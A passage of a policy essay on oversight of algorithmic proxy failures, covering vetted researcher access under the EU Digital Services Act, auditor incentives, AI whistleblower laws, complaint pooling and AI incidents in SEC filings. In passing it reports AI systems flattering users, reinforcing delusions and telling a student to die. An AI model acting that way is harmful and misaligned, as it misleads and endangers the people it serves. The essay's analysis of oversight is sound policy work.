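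To pass the vetting, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The European Commission adds that they must commit to publishing their results and may request only the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU. The commitment to publish is valuable because it stops findings from being known only to the platform and the regulator. But the affiliation requirement would probably exclude a newsroom such as ProPublica, or an individual such as Guillaume Chaslot, who tested YouTube's recommendations on his own.

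The EU adopted the Act in 2022, but researchers could not use the vetted route until a delegated act, a set of detailed rules from the Commission, took effect on 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) reported. The route for public data has been open longer, with discouraging results. The Weizenbaum Institute found that in the route's first year researchers met inconsistent application forms, platforms that stalled requests, and poor data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) still described significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. Vetting could become another bottleneck, because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, which leaves much of the work to one regulator.

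The Commission can fine platforms that obstruct researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. That was more than two years after the Act began to apply to the largest platforms, so a researcher who wants to study an election cannot count on enforcement to secure the data in time.

Article 40 does not cover audits of a hospital's risk score or a teacher rating, since neither belongs to a platform. Outside its scope, researchers often have to test a system without permission, and may break its terms of use by creating automated accounts or collecting outputs in bulk. A safe harbour would protect them. This is a commitment, made by a company or set in law, not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, protect personal data and report what they find. Longpre and colleagues proposed such protection for AI in 2025, together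 with a standard way to disclose flaws.

Software companies have long had similar arrangements for security flaws, and usually ask researchers not to publish a flaw until the company has fixed it. There is less reason to delay publishing a proxy failure. A published security flaw can help an attacker, but knowing that a hospital's cost score ranks sick patients too low does not help anyone attack the hospital, and each month of delay leaves more patients without care. A ranking system is a harder case, because spammers could exploit a detailed account of its weights.

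### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor under contract to a company can see far more than an outside researcher, but may depend on that company for income. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators were involved before each release. It does not require an outside audit, so a company that involved no outsiders could presumably comply by saying so.

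Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires audits from 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to host outside evaluators, though a company can withdraw or narrow a pledge more easily than it can escape a legal duty. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November one of its two sponsors was reworking the bill to add audits of AI systems that help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

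These measures concentrate on companies that build frontier models. Saxena reports that firms that only use other companies' AI tools would have the lightest duties under the federal bill. That makes sense for the catastrophic risks the bill covers, but proxy failures like the one in the healthcare-cost algorithm would call for heavier duties on users than on builders. In that case the hospital held both the scores and the medical records, and as far as the published record shows, the seller had not compared them.

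Payment can affect an audit without anyone lying. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from the seller of a risk score, and believes a critical report would raise its chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. A critical report would then cost the firm an expected $400,000 a year. The firm could avoid this loss by checking only how accurately the score predicts cost. That is a legitimate test and the score would pass it, so the report would be true, but it would miss the failure.

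For proxy failures, what an audit examines therefore matters at least as much as who conducts it. A regulator could specify the measure and the groups to compare, assign auditors from an approved list, and pay them from a levy on operators. This would weaken auditors' financial tie to the operators they audit, though an assigned auditor may know the product less well than one the operator had chosen. If the regulator chose a poor measure, every audit would use it, so auditors should be free to add their own.

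The auditor also needs the label the algorithm is trained to predict, the scores, later outcomes and the company's earlier experiments. These are more useful than source code, which would not have shown whether Houston's scores measured good teaching. If retraining a large model would cost too much, the auditor could ask the company to change one ranking weight for a random group of users and measure the effect under supervision.

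Outside evaluators may also need legal protection. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the California law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation if they report a danger or assist a government investigation. An evaluator that warned the authorities could lose access to the developer's next model.

### What employees may safely report

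In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The law offered him little protection, because most US whistleblower rules for private companies cover reports of illegal conduct, and the dangers he and his colleagues feared mostly involved conduct that was legal. Proxy failures raise the same difficulty, because a company that optimises for cost or clicks is usually not breaking the law.

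The table compares the main rules by what staff may report.

| Rule | Reports it protects | Does it cover lawful but harmful optimisation? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Suspected breaches of law | No |
| California's SB 53 | Suspected breaches of the Act; dangers from catastrophic risks, for some staff | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Suspected breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Yes, if it endangers health or safety |
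| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | No |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Suspected breaches of federal law; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Yes, if it endangers health, safety or national security |

Under SB 53's definition of catastrophe, a single incident has to reach the threshold. LawAI observes that a model could threaten hundreds of lives at different times and in different ways without meeting this definition. A chatbot that reinforced delusions would harm its users in this way, one at a time. The definition also covers only a few kinds of danger, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model.

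When staff report such dangers, SB 53 protects only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). LawAI thinks the group probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but that courts may have to decide. The person who notices a proxy failure may well work outside safety. At Facebook, data scientists who measured the feed's performance found much of the evidence against its ranking metric. The law also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models.

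Some of SB 53's other provisions would be useful in a broader law. The statute, as published on FindLaw, bars developers from using contracts to prevent protected reports, so an agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo could not block one. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern, and inform the board every quarter. Such a channel might have brought Facebook's 2018 surveys to its directors' attention, but it would have helped less by April 2020, when Zuckerberg already knew about the problem and opposed a broad fix.

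The fine for retaliation looks weak as a deterrent, though an employee can also sue for damages. California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

In Europe, the AI Office runs a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. LawAI notes that the EU directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which matters when spouses work in the same industry. An employee who knew that a provider had concealed a serious incident could use these protections. But if the employee knew only that a lawful optimisation target was making users miserable, there might be no breach to report.

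The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would come closest to covering proxy failures. It defines an "AI violation" to include failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this the bill's most important feature, because the whistleblower does not have to identify a broken law.

If an analyst at the company that sells the cost score found that it ranks very ill patients too low, and her managers refused to change the label, she could reasonably describe the ranking as a danger to public health and the refusal as a failure to respond. A Facebook data scientist with evidence that ranking rewards political insults would find it harder to meet the definition, because worse public debate is not obviously a danger to health or safety. Research on teenagers' mental health would fit the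 definition better.

The bill also excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, and gives word processors and map navigation as examples. A company might argue that the exclusion covers a social media app. Congress could remove the doubt by basing the exclusion on what a system does to people instead of how common it is.

The bill would protect staff who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers, but not those who go to journalists. It would have protected someone like Haugen for giving information to Congress but not for giving documents to the Wall Street Journal. Even for reports to Congress, it would protect only lawful acts, so an employer could still object to how a whistleblower had copied the documents.

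Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, twice the lost pay, and damages that include legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. Unlike the securities law Haugen used, the bill offers no financial reward. It is also unclear how a court would treat lost shares, which can be worth more to an AI researcher than several years' salary.

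Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

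### Notices, and somewhere to send complaints

People can complain about an algorithm only if they know it affected them. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require organisations that use listed high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but a patient would first need some reason to suspect one.

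A notice that says only "we use AI" would not give patient B that reason. A better one would say that the clinic chose patients for extra nursing care by predicting next year's medical costs, that it did not choose B, and that B's doctor can request a review. A seriously ill patient who misses appointments because the clinic is far away could see at once that their low costs don't reflect how ill they are. Naming the proxy in plain words lets the people affected help explain a harm as well as detect it.

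The hospital in the audit scored nearly 50,000 patients, and most of them would probably ignore such a letter. The hospital could write only to patients with several chronic conditions who fell below the threshold, but to produce that list it would have to do most of the audit. Adding a line to a letter that patients already receive would cost less, and doctors could receive the same information for all their patients.

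Complaints then need to reach someone who can compare them. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same score and each receives three complaints a year. No single hospital would have much reason to investigate, but a body that pooled the complaints would see 120 about one product. If every notice named the product and hospitals reported how many notices they sent, the body could also calculate a complaint rate. A rate of 120 per 600,000 notices, against 30 per 600,000 for a rival product, would justify asking the seller to compare patients' scores with how ill they were. It would not prove a proxy failure, because the two products may rank different kinds of patient.

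SB 53 creates a limited public reporting channel. California's Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and its form must include a question about why the event qualifies as one. Few people outside a company could answer that question about a frontier model. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public.

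A body that pools reports also needs the power to check what operators tell it. An official misled Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 inquiry into Robodebt. Access to the government's 2014 legal advice would have helped the Ombudsman more than several thousand further complaints.

### What companies told investors about 1,901 incidents

Companies could, in principle, report their own failures without a rule that names AI. *Whose Risks Count?* offers some evidence on whether they do, from filings with the SEC. The evidence on voluntary reporting is indirect, because listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. But the companies judge which harms meet that standard, and the SEC has declined to adopt specific rules for AI.

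The researchers collected 9,001 incidents recorded in three public databases between January 2016 and September 2026. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had filed reports with the SEC both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. An incident counted as disclosed if the company had mentioned the same type of risk.

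Companies never mentioned the relevant type of risk for 950 incidents, or half of the total. They mentioned it before and after the incident in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. A general warning counted as a mention, so these figures probably overstate how much investors learned. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7%).

All these incidents were already in public databases, so companies rarely reported even harms that others had exposed. They had even less reason to report harms that nobody else knew about. But the 1.7% covers only filings to investors, and a company may explain a failure on its own website, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's flattery. OpenAI was not in the sample, which included only companies that file with the SEC.

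Disclosure varied by type of harm. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but no filing before or after mentioned that type of risk.

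The researchers suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. A person injured by a driverless car can sue, but no particular person can sue over damage to public debate. Proxy failures often cost the operator little, and some raise its revenue, so disclosures to investors are likely to miss many of them. However, the study does not separate proxy failures from other harms, so it cannot show how often companies fail to mention them. The healthcare-cost algorithm would probably count as discrimination, which companies failed to mention in more than half of cases.

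The share of incidents whose risk type companies never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though some of the added disclosure may be boilerplate. The researchers cite earlier work on cybersecurity which found that, after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed the risk regardless of how exposed they were. Disclosure barely changed for incidents that harmed society, and companies left out the relevant risk for 96% of those since 2024.

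Companies that had only used a system had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had supplied it. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, perhaps because a harm has to be enormous to matter to investors in such a large company. A failure that cost patients $50 million would equal 0.01% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 billion. A reporting rule for proxy failures therefore needs a trigger based on harm to people, since one based on harm to shareholders would exempt the biggest operators from reporting most of the damage they do.

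### Where the aviation analogy fails

People often treat aviation's confidential reporting system as a model for reporting AI problems. The system removes names and mostly keeps reports from being used in enforcement. It works well for near misses because a pilot who lines up with the wrong runway usually realises it within seconds, has been in personal danger, and can explain what happened in a paragraph.

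When a cost score ranks patient B below patient A, nobody sees a near miss, because the failure appears only when many patients are compared. A confidential reporting channel for hospital staff would therefore mostly collect visible problems, such as false alarms and software crashes. It could still help an analyst who had found a gap that managers wanted to ignore, so it would be useful alongside a duty to measure, though it could not adequately replace one.

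Anonymity also works less well than in aviation. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so a report can describe a confusing cockpit display without identifying the airline. A report about a social network that gives 30 points for a significant comment would identify Facebook without naming it. If only five employees had read the study behind the report, managers could probably guess who had sent it.

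Confidentiality encourages candour, and some laws already make it the default. SB 53 exempts incident reports, risk assessments and employees' reports from California's public records law. Officials may share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security. Under the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents to authorities but need not tell the public.

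Some evidence supports publishing reports. *Whose Risks Count?* cites one study which found that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, and another which found that AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Both studies show that publicity can help, but neither compared public reports with confidential reports to a capable regulator, which might also have worked.

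A confidential report is useful only if its recipient can act on it. LawAI warns that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. A lawful proxy failure reported to either might lead to no action. Other customers would also not learn of it. When Obermeyer and colleagues published their audit, every hospital that used a cost-based score could learn that it should check its own, which a confidential report to one agency would not have made possible.

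### Trade secrets, privacy and outside checks

A single report can contain parts with different levels of secrecy. The table gives one possible division for an algorithm like the cost score.

| Reader | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | Proxy, intended goal, yardsticks, gaps between groups, number of people affected |
| Customers | The public part, plus tests of other labels |
| Vetted researchers | Individual scores and outcomes, in a secure setting |
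| Regulator and auditor | Everything, including code and the changes that the company refused |

Companies can seldom argue convincingly that disclosing a proxy would do them serious harm. YouTube announced its proxy in 2012, and a rival gains little from learning that a score predicts medical costs. Exact weights are more sensitive because competitors could copy them and publishers could tailor posts to them. But some secrecy claims also protect a company from embarrassment, so someone outside the company should decide which claims are valid.

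Under the Digital Services Act, if a platform thinks that a vetted researcher's request would seriously endanger trade secrets or security, it has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request. When it asks, it must propose another way of providing suitable data. The regulator then decides. Houston's teachers had no such procedure when SAS claimed that its calculation was secret.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule is sensible, but five years is too short for proxy failures. Failures in hidden scores and rankings have taken up to six years to become public, so a company could lawfully destroy the relevant page before anyone knew to ask for it. Keeping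 documents for ten years would cost little more.

Privacy is a stronger reason for withholding data, especially in medicine. Even averages can reveal details of a patient's health. If a small clinic reports that its two Black patients above the threshold have seven chronic conditions on average, the one with five can work out that the other has nine. Statistical agencies commonly withhold figures for very small groups, and a reporting regime could do the same. This would hide small clinics' results, but the seller could still publish combined figures for all its customers.

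Outside researchers can still do much of their checking through secure access. A hospital can keep the records on its own computers, let vetted researchers run their analysis there, and release only the results, once it has checked that the results identify nobody. This is slower than sharing a file, and other researchers would need the same access to repeat the work. Secure access also depends on regulators employing people who understand the requests. LawAI recommends that California's agencies build such expertise to evaluate AI incidents. An agency judging a cost score would also need someone who knows how hospitals record illness.
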